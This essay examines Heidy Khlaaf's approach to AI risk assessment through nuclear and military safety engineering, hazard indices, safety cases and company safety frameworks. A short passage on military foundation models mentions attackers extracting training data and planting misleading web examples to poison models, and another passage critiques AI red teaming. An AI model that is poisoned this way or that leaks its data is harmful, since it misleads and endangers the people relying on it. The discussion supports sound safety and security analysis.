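# Heidy Khlaaf on AI risk assessment and safety-critical engineering

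## How nuclear and other safety-critical industries decide what is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the Chief AI Scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York. According to the institute's profile *Heidy Khlaaf*, she earned a doctorate in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software meets its specification, at University College London, and has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. At OpenAI she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. At the security firm Trail of Bits she directed engineering for the AI assurance team and led cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute. She also sits on ISO SC 42, the international standards committee for AI.

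Khlaaf argues that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of nuclear, aviation and defence safety without meeting the standards that give those words their meaning. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that, as a result, developers now decide for themselves how much danger the public must bear, and that this decision belongs to democratic institutions.

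Judging that argument takes some knowledge of what the older industries do, and of how well it has worked.

### Hazard, risk and threshold

In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or assets, including when the system works as intended. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, such as excess pressure in a vessel at a chemical plant. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard becomes reality and the severity of what follows. Excess pressure is the same hazard in a vessel beside a school as in an identical one in an empty field, but the risk is much greater beside the school because more people could be hurt.

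An engineer can estimate a risk without knowing whether it is too high. To judge that, Khlaaf and Myers West use two concepts from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society or a person is willing to bear. A risk threshold is based on that tolerance, so engineers can't find it just by measuring the equipment. Someone must act on any risk above the threshold, while a risk below it may be left as it is.

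### Estimating accidents that have not happened

Until the 1970s, American regulators picked the worst reactor accident they thought credible and required designs that could survive it, without calculating the odds of an accident. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Solomon and Nelson (1982) object that this approach leaves the judgment of what is credible to intuition. An accident dismissed as "incredible" may still carry more risk than a credible one if its consequences are bad enough.

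Probabilistic risk assessment replaced intuition with calculation. It uses two kinds of diagram to combine the probabilities of the events that lead to accidents into an estimate of how often accidents will happen.

An event tree starts from one initial failure and branches into the events that could follow. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Either the emergency cooling works and the accident ends, or it fails and the fuel begins to melt. If the fuel melts, the containment building either holds or leaks. The frequency of each outcome is the frequency of the break multiplied by the probability of every branch on the path to that outcome.

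The branch probabilities come from a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event, such as the failure of the emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. If there are two pumps and each fails to start 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the cooling fails about 1.1 times in 1,000, mostly because of the power supply. The pipe break then leads to melting fuel about once in 900,000 years. Operators still divide the work this way. EDF Energy, for example, uses fault trees for the failure of safety systems and event trees for the frequency of core damage from each initial failure.

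The method is useful because it needs records only of pumps, valves and operators, not of the accident itself. This mattered for its first full application, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Commercial reactors of the kind it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only melt rates above roughly 1 in 70 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team wrote that the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured". They put the melt rate at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million.

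Critics attacked the study's numbers. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", as the agency's historian recounts in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had put the risk too high or too low, but was sure that they had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The Commission disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, in March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. It also restored the method's credibility, because the accident involved both a small loss of coolant and operator error, which Rasmussen's team had identified as major routes to a meltdown.

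The team probably identified the right kind of accident but underestimated its probability. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in the roughly 440 reactor-years accumulated by the end of 1979 would have been about 2 per cent. By 1982, Solomon and Nelson could cite current estimates of 4 to 8 in 10,000, eight to sixteen times the earlier figure.

Nuclear engineers assessed risk without an accident record, but they had years of data on the components, a physical theory of how fuel melts, and a fairly complete list of where the radioactivity was. Even so, they were badly overconfident. Both points matter for any argument that treats nuclear practice as a model. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that the method is still weak on human and organisational causes, and that the NRC has therefore kept its older principle of defence in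 depth, which layers safety systems that are very unlikely to fail together.

### From estimates to safety goals

Rasmussen's team declined to say whether the risk they had calculated was acceptable, and left that judgment to "a broader segment of society". Solomon and Nelson collected about 90 of the proposals that soon followed and found little consensus. The suggested limits on core melt or serious core damage alone ranged from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 220 per reactor-year.

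Khlaaf and Myers West use Starr's 1981 proposal as their example. Its upper limit was about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, which Starr took to be the level of routine risk that people normally accept. The design target was 10,000 times lower, at 1 death per 100 million people a year, and the gap was meant to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Solomon and Nelson thought a gap that large might cancel the benefit of having a number at all.

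Khlaaf and Myers West give the design target as 10<sup>-8</sup> and, in brackets, as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but 10<sup>-8</sup> is 0.01 per million. The same mismatch appears in the NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, so it may well come from Starr's article. The intended figure is more likely 10<sup>-8</sup>. Solomon and Nelson list 10<sup>-8</sup>, and Starr described the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The *Reactor Safety Study* puts deaths from lightning, tornadoes and hurricanes together at a little over 1 per million Americans a year, and a hundredth of that is about 10<sup>-8</sup>.

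Starr's figures were a proposal from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body of the power industry, and never became the rule. The NRC took seven years to set its own. An expert advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980. Two workshops followed in 1981, with participants from industry, universities and public interest groups, then public comment and a two-year trial. The final policy of 1986 has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the risk of accidental death at 1 in 1,600 a year, which makes the first objective about 1 in 1.6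 million a year, some 160 times stricter than Starr's upper limit.

The Commission also used engineering targets that are easier to check against a design. In the 1983 trial version of its policy, it said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It dropped that figure from the 1986 statement, though the figure remained a subsidiary objective. In the 1986 statement it also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactivity should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. None of these numbers replaces the ordinary regulations, and under the policy they cannot be the sole basis for a licence.

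This history supports much of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, since a public body set the thresholds after open debate. But engineers wrote the first draft, and the core-melt figure of 1 in 10,000 was the one the industry's own association had asked for. Other industries also use different thresholds. Water Power Magazine's table of tolerable loss of life criteria lists 1 in a million a year for US nuclear facilities, 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in Britain and 1 in 1,000 for Canadian dams. Because there is no single established threshold, somebody has to choose one for a new technology.

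The choice also depends on whether regulators count individual or societal risk. Individual risk is the annual probability that a given person dies, while societal risk concerns the probability of an event that kills many people at once. If one reactor has 1,000 neighbours and an identical one has 100,000, each neighbour may face the same individual risk, but a single accident at the second site could kill a hundred times as many people. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving such disasters extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that one accident killing 1,000 people would count as much as nearly 4,000 separate deaths. The Commission did not adopt this. Its cancer objective is nominally the societal one, but in practice it is an average over individuals, as NRC staff acknowledged in a 1998 paper, so a reactor near a city can meet it about as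 easily as one in a desert.

British law also requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. A plant whose risk is well below the limit can still break the law by leaving out a cheap safety valve. The similar American principle is "as low as reasonably achievable". In 1980, the NRC's advisers suggested applying it by having operators spend up to $1 million to avert one delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert one early death. The Commission removed the phrase from its safety goals in 1983, and the final policy contains no cost-benefit figure.

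### Failures by chance and failures by design

The calculations so far treat failures as random, which is reasonable for a pump. Its bearings wear out, and the manufacturer can use records from thousands of similar pumps to quote an average time between failures. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design or specification, and it happens whenever the conditions that trigger it are present. Khlaaf's example is two parts of a program that wrongly access the same piece of data at the same moment. Engineers can remove such a fault only by changing the design. Adding a backup, which protects against a worn bearing in a pump, doesn't help if the backup runs the same faulty program, because both copies fail under the same conditions.

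Khlaaf concludes that techniques built on random failure rates will not find the flaws that matter in software, and are even less suited to finding them in AI models. Nuclear engineers have made a similar complaint for decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that nuclear risk assessments assume that plants have no design problems, although hundreds are found each year, and that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail. Rasmussen's team had found vessel failure too unlikely to affect total risk, but embrittlement of the vessel later forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to shut down.

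IEC 61508, an international standard that Khlaaf has audited against, deals with both kinds of failure through the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), a graded target for how rarely a safety function may fail when needed. For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
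| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | fails between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | fails between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | fails between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Water Power Magazine's table gives the Dutch figure for existing facilities as a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year. If society accepts that risk for the resident nearest the chemical vessel, and a rupture would kill that resident half the time, the tolerable rate of ruptures is once in 50,000 years. The pressure rises dangerously once in 10 years, so the automatic shutdown faces 5,000 demands in that period and may miss only one, which is SIL 3. Under the Dutch figure for new facilities, 1 in a million, the shutdown on the same vessel may fail only 1 time in 50,000, and the requirement rises to SIL 4. The required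 SIL cannot be calculated until a tolerable risk has been set, and this is the technical core of Khlaaf's complaint about AI.

Showing that the shutdown meets its level is harder than working out the level. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 15,000 realistic demands without a failure. For software, the standard therefore relies heavily on process, and calls for more rigorous methods of specification, design and review at higher levels. An SIL 3 label on a program reflects how carefully people built it more than it reflects a measured failure rate.

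### The safety case

In Britain, a plant's operator brings together the hazards, thresholds, calculations and test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The regulator then challenges it. Offshore oil and gas came under this regime after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The argument depends heavily on the stated use and environment. A case for a shutdown system on one vessel does not transfer to a vessel containing a different chemical, and an operator who changes the process has to redo the argument.

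Having a safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for some thirty years, and had missed the design flaw that most probably caused the fire.

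## 2022–2023: a hazard analysis method for AI systems

Khlaaf's first method for AI came out of her work at OpenAI. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) applied hazard analysis to Codex, the company's code-writing model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) had published a summary of the findings a year earlier. The analysis covered Codex as customers would use it, through an interface that let outside programmers send the model any prompt. It looked for hazards in how people might use the model and in export law, copyright and the job market for programmers.

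The team began with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do before anyone asks how a system using it could cause harm. They needed this step because nobody knew Codex's abilities the way reactor engineers know what a pump can do. Codex handled two or three related variables but performed poorly with four or more. It never correctly wrote code that had to coordinate several processes running at once. The team used these results to judge how likely each hazard was.

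To grade severity, they started from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It sorts accidents into four categories by deaths, injuries, environmental damage and money lost. Khlaaf and colleagues added harms that a text generator can cause. Their category 2, "critical", includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that could put several people in hospital, as well as errors with serious consequences for many people. They combined the category with a letter for frequency, from A to E, and called the result a Hazard Risk Index. A hazard rated 2B is critical and probable. Each rating led to a decision:

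| Frequency | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Stop operations | Stop operations | Stop operations | Accept after management review |
| B Probable | Stop operations | Stop operations | Upper management decides | Accept after management review |
| C Occasional | Stop operations | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Accept |
| D Remote | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Accept after management review | Accept |
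| E Improbable | Accept after management review | Accept after management review | Accept after management review | Accept |

The team rated biased code at 2B, which their table listed as a reason to stop operations. Their example was a program that assumes there are only two genders and so misgenders some of its users. They lowered the rating to 2C with usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation and better training data.

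These reductions were guesses, and the team called the size of each control's effect an open question. They rated the danger that Codex might help someone build a weapons system at 1E, because the model could not yet write anything so complex, and at 3E once OpenAI limited the number of requests. The second rating is hard to follow because it lowers the severity score, and a limit on requests might make the weapon less likely but would not make it less deadly.

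The table also lets the developer's own managers accept a risk. Under the military standard, a designated authority decides, and for the two highest levels of risk a representative of the command responsible for the people exposed must formally agree. Khlaaf's first framework therefore had the weakness she later criticised in the industry. She took a different position in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for advice on AI accountability. In *Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, she wrote that legislatures and regulators must help set risk thresholds. Without their involvement, she argued, the public implicitly accepts the thresholds of people with an interest in selling the technology.

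By then Khlaaf had moved to Trail of Bits and published her March 2023 paper, which the firm used to launch a commercial practice in AI assurance. In it she found a different gap in the Codex framework. The framework did not make clear how to apply the analysis to the many uses of a general model such as GPT-3, and its hazard sources, such as "Application" and "System Design", were too broad to help an assessor identify particular hazards.

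### Why alignment is a requirement

Much of the 2023 paper is about vocabulary. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values or intent. An engineer would use the word "requirement" for a statement of what people want from a system, and would treat safety separately, because a system can do exactly what people want and still hurt someone.

Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that forces a motorcyclist to brake harder than this as it moves into its turning lane meets the first requirement but breaks the second.

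Khlaaf argues that a car fully aligned with human values, including not hurting motorcyclists, would still need a risk assessment. In her view, good intentions do not reveal which harms will follow from acting on them, so a developer can't offer alignment training as a substitute.

Alignment remains relevant to safety under this reply. Khlaaf and her OpenAI colleagues had listed it as a source of hazards. They gave a 2B rating to Codex's tendency to respond to buggy code with more bugs, even when the programmer had made the mistake by accident. An alignment researcher could accept Khlaaf's distinction and still believe that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals will cause the worst harms. That disagreement is about what will happen, so definitions cannot settle it.

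### Borrowed methods

Khlaaf also thought AI researchers were borrowing the wrong techniques. One was failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list what each part of a system does and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often its cause occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. A failure scored 8, 3 and 5 gets 120, so it takes priority over one scored 9, 2 and 4, which gets 72.

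Khlaaf rejects FMEA and other methods built on random failure rates because an AI model's failures are systematic. These failures can also emerge from interactions between parts when no single part has broken. For this point she relies on Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which treats safety as a property of the whole system.

Some industry practitioners were more hopeful about FMEA. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies and concluded that FMEA could help structure assessments of social and ethical risks. They concluded the same about System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between the parts of a system. Khlaaf also recommends STPA. The interviews recorded first impressions, so they are weak evidence that either method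 would catch real harms, but they suggest that Khlaaf's objection applies mainly to the scores. A team can list how each step of a process might go wrong without knowing any failure rates, and *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among its non-probabilistic strategies for systems built on language models.

Security threat scoring has a different problem. Security engineers protect a system from outside threats, so schemes such as DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rank individual weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Safety engineers try to prevent harm caused by the system, which may involve no attacker and no such weakness, as when a chatbot gives a parent bad medical advice. Khlaaf would keep threat analysis as one part of a safety assessment. She also calls the scores subjective, which is fair, though a rating of 2B with no data behind it is subjective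 too.

Her objection to the term "red teaming" has been the most lasting. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, and later updating the model. Khlaaf points out that this does not test any defence in action. She would call it boundary or stress testing, which means trying unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. A customer who hears "red teaming" may wrongly believe that the model has passed a test of its defences. Khlaaf had used the term loosely herself in the Codex framework, which lists red teaming exercises as a way to verify the controls on biased code.

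The term "red teaming" has remained in use despite Khlaaf's objection to it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic and a US executive order made red teaming a key part of AI evaluation. Her underlying criticism has found more support. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the practice has narrowed to flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and surroundings interact. Even *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes red teaming by the public, concedes that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". The name can be defended on the grounds that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the older practice, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) holds. But that paper also recommends that AI red teams test the ordinary software around the model.

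### The method and its worked example

Khlaaf prefers MIL-STD-882E as a starting point because it covers the whole system, including its hardware, software, operators and operating environment. She adds the operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its developer has to say which conditions the safety claim covers.

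Roads and weather are mostly irrelevant to a chatbot, so Khlaaf defines the domain through five categories. Her worked example is a skin cancer image classifier that is used on skin that is not white, although its training data did not properly represent every group of patients.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
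| Users | Everyone who builds, uses or supervises the system, or whose data it contains | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Race, sex, age, disability and similar attributes | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, computing power and money | Data |

An assessor goes through the combinations of these categories and asks what could go wrong in each. For example, the classifier might miss a cancer or call it benign. The assessor then scores the hazard for severity and frequency, and repeats the cycle of choosing mitigations and rescoring until no undesirable risk remains.

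Khlaaf rates the classifier at 2B and leaves the columns for mitigations and the second score blank. She puts the hazard in category 2, which includes serious errors affecting many people, but a missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1. The choice of category makes no difference at first, because under the Codex table operations must stop at both 1B and 2B. It would matter if the developer collected more images of darker skin and missed cancers became occasional instead of probable. Upper management could then accept the remaining risk at 2C, but operations would still have to stop at 1C.

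The Department of Defense ranks removing a hazard through design as the most effective mitigation, and signs, procedures and training as the least effective. It warns against relying on the least effective kind alone when a hazard is critical or catastrophic. A label telling people with darker skin not to trust the result would therefore be a poor mitigation. The developer could also narrow the ODD and offer the classifier only to people with light skin. This would lower the risk of a missed diagnosis but exclude patients who were already underrepresented in the training data.

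### The missing likelihood

Scoring a hazard requires some idea of how often it will occur. Khlaaf puts estimating this likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem, because knowing how a model is designed to learn does not reveal what it will learn.

This matters less for the skin cancer classifier, because a developer can run it on photographs with known diagnoses, separate the results by skin tone and count the missed cancers. A language model is harder to test, because there is no fixed set of questions and often no agreed right answer.

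Khlaaf's own example of a language model whose biased output harms some groups shows the difficulty. She rates the harm as critical and "occasional", with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but does not say what the probability is measured against. If it is each response, a service that gives a million responses a day would produce at least a thousand harmful ones daily, which does not fit the ordinary meaning of "occasional". The Codex team had rated nearly the same hazard as "probable" before any controls. Khlaaf calls her later example informal, and the two ratings may concern different systems. Still, the "probable" rating would mean stopping operations, while the "occasional" rating would leave the matter to managers.

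The Department of Defense warns in its military standard that engineers cannot assess software risk from severity and probability alone, because past failures are a poor guide to the failure rate of a new program. The standard instead requires more rigorous analysis as the software's control and the severity of a possible failure increase. Engineers must analyse everything down to the code if the software commands dangerous hardware, nobody can intervene, and a failure could kill someone. They can stop at the architecture if the software only supplies information to an operator.

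Khlaaf bases her score on the standard's grid of severity and frequency but leaves this part out. The omission is partly justified, because inspecting an AI model's code reveals little about behaviour it learned from data. She also says that hazard analysis should never be the only technique. But the degree of control would be quite easy to apply to AI. A model that drafts a bank transfer for a clerk to approve is less dangerous than the same model with permission to send the money, and an assessor can see this without estimating any probability.

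Some users of the standard doubt that it is ready for AI. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from a US Army aviation safety office, Mutuel (2024) warned that existing hazard analyses may not suit systems with such flexible uses. Mutuel thought STPA would help but would not be a complete solution, and listed AI among the subjects for a planned revision, MIL-STD-882F. A supplement that the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued in May 2026 is still based on 882E.

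### A separate assessment for every use

Khlaaf asks for a new risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, and she lists 17 fields of application. Within one field, the main entries she gives for users, vectors, protected characteristics and assets make 6,384 combinations (8 × 6 × 19 × 7). No team will examine them one at a time, so in practice the categories can only serve as a checklist.

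The larger difficulty is that people keep inventing new uses for AI systems. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots, argues that hazard analysis fails when it starts from a fixed list of functions, because an open-ended instruction can immediately create a new function and a new hazard.

Khlaaf draws an analogy with aircraft type certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and has no procedure for a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive. Khlaaf likewise thinks it would be unproductive, and contrary to established safety practice, to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. She thinks assessors should start from the uses that somebody intends.

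*From Silos to Systems* (2024), in which a team tried hazard analysis on a general-purpose image generator, provides some support for this. When the team defined the system as "use of the demo", the definition was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. Once they narrowed it to a single use, making videos, they could point to the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

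But an aircraft manufacturer knows that it is building an aircraft, while the developer of a general model sells it before anyone has settled on a use. The hospital or start-up that builds a product on the model may know nothing about the training data, which is where the skin cancer hazard arose. The analogy also allows for assessing the model itself. The Federal Aviation Administration issues type certificates for engines, which go into many different aircraft, and the aircraft manufacturer must then show that the whole design is airworthy. An AI developer could likewise test a model's general limits and publish the results, and leave each customer to assess its own product. Khlaaf's approach at OpenAI, with capabilities first and hazards afterwards, was already close to this.

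### The nuclear comparison

In an October 2023 essay for TIME, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) observed that some prominent AI researchers wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear energy, and that others likened AI's extinction risk to that of nuclear war. She objected that the argument about extinction depended on a "hypothetical and unproven" risk that models like ChatGPT would soon lead to artificial general intelligence.

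Under the licensing regime Khlaaf had described to the NTIA, an operator receives a licence only after the regulator accepts its safety case. An AI company that makes the comparison would, if held to the same regime, have to declare what its model is for and in what conditions it works, accept a risk threshold set by someone else, and produce the evidence before release.

Khlaaf had told the NTIA that such processes would be too rigorous for AI systems where little is at stake. She had also argued against a general licence for AI systems and asked for rules that mostly follow those of each existing sector. Sector rules suit a skin cancer classifier, which already falls under medical regulation, but they are less suited to the danger those researchers had in mind, which comes from abilities that a general model would carry into every sector at once.

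## 2024–2025: risk thresholds and the safety language of AI companies

In *Mind the Gap* (October 2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker examined military uses of foundation models, which are large AI models trained for general use and adapted to many tasks. They argued that policymakers worried about AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon but neglected its use in surveillance and in choosing targets. As precedents, they cited Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. These are not foundation models, but they rely on personal data, which commercial foundation models are also trained on.

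Much of the paper is about security. Attackers can recover training data from a model's answers, or plant misleading examples on web pages that developers later collect. A military buyer can't rule out such tampering, because nobody has a full record of where the data came from or who labelled it. Safety-critical industries require this kind of record, which engineers call traceability. Khlaaf and her co-authors concluded that it "may be impossible to guarantee the security of these systems" to the level military use requires. A model built only for the military might have better records, but they expected it to keep making errors and leaking data.

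### Who decides what is tolerable

In their April 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West ask who should set the risk threshold that a system has to meet. Their answer comes from Starr, who divided risk analysis into questions that science can answer, such as how often a valve sticks, and questions of public policy, such as how many deaths to accept in exchange for a power station. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and he saw experts in decision-making posts as a sign of autocracy. He did not oppose dangerous technology; he had worked on the Manhattan Project and thought Truman was right to use the atomic bomb. Khlaaf and Myers West infer that if the United States could set risk thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union, competition with China is a poor excuse for not setting them now.

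Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable, because no legislature or international body has done so. They say AI developers are replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, which speeds up military adoption of AI at a lower standard of safety. They call this "safety revisionism", and it need not be intentional. They also blame talk of alignment for making safety sound optional, and quote a speech in which US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" while calling for reliable power plants. Reliable power plants depend on safety engineering, so the quotation shows that the word has lost its older meaning for some politicians, but not that alignment researchers are to blame.

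Starr's own work complicates the division of labour, because his 1981 figures were an expert's recommendation of how many deaths to tolerate. Engineers also drafted the NRC's first goals. A more useful distinction is between proposing a limit and making the final decision on it. An AI company could propose a limit without usurping anyone's authority if a public body could reject it.

The paper also draws a doubtful link between autocracy and "societal" risk. Starr contrasted a system that simply adds up harm with one that counts a year of disability for one person as worse than a day each for 365 people. Khlaaf and Myers West associate the first system with autocracies and equate it with societal risk in the modern sense. But it is not autocratic for a regulator to be more cautious about disasters by giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, as the NRC's advisers proposed.

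### The charges and the texts

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as a proposal for AI safety cases by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Safety Cases*, 2024).

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse Google DeepMind of using safety cases backwards. In older practice, the threshold is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. They quote the company describing "a robustness target set based on a safety case". This would be like a chemical plant using its own safety case to decide how often its emergency shutdown may fail.

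The quotation comes from the framework's launch in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version two months before the criticism appeared, and that version called a safety case "an assessable argument". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a safety case in its glossary as an argument showing how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. That is close to the engineering definition, so this charge was already partly out of date in April 2025. The company still decides for itself what level is acceptable.

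Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that Anthropic and Clymer's team leave "catastrophe" undefined, which is unfair to both of the texts they cite. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Clymer and colleagues also used thousands of deaths as an example. The complaint fits Anthropic's current policy better. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats as one example, and leaves legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, to separate documents. It does set a scale for new biological and chemical weapons, namely an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

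As the complaint says, neither company sets a numerical threshold, but Clymer and colleagues include one in their definition of a safety case. It must show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". They want regulators to set lower probability limits for worse outcomes.

Their figure is only an illustration, but how strict it looks depends on what the threshold measures. If the 0.1 per cent chance is per year and the catastrophe would kill 3,000 Americans, the expected toll is three deaths a year. That is an annual risk of about 1 in 110 million for each person in the United States, which just meets Starr's design target of 1 in 100 million. But Rasmussen's team put the annual chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million, and 0.1 per cent is 100,000 times higher. The total risk also grows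 with the number of systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. If each ran one system at the 0.1 per cent limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 11 per cent. Khlaaf and Myers West maintain that choosing between these measures is a political decision.

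Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise developers and defence agencies for relying on general benchmarks instead of testing a system for its stated use. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks mainly to decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, which then tests for specific threats, such as a group with modest resources seeking a biological weapon. This is more focused than the criticism suggests, but it does not cover ordinary errors, such as a mistranslation that could lead to an air strike. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Israeli forces using foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models have performed poorly in Arabic.

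Khlaaf and Myers West warn that familiar safety terms can mislead the officials responsible for a risk. For example, a buyer might read Google DeepMind's framework as approval for military targeting, although the company doesn't present it that way. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that a Pentagon task force on foundation models chose capability evaluations over traditional safety methods. They don't identify an official who approved an unsafe system because of such terms, so this part of their case remains a prediction.

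### What the frameworks contain in 2026

Both companies have expanded their frameworks since the 2025 paper, but neither has adopted a numerical limit on risk.

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | "Severe" and "significant" harm, which the glossary does not define | "Catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning |
| Example of a capability threshold | The model helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon |
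| What the developer should show | A safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely |
| Numerical limit on risk | None | None |
| Who accepts the risk | An internal "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and an oversight trust if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers |
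| Outside review | At the company's discretion | Required if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information from the public version, or if the trust asks for it |

The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the new version is an improvement but still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind admits to "some level of subjective analysis" and says it balances safety with innovation.

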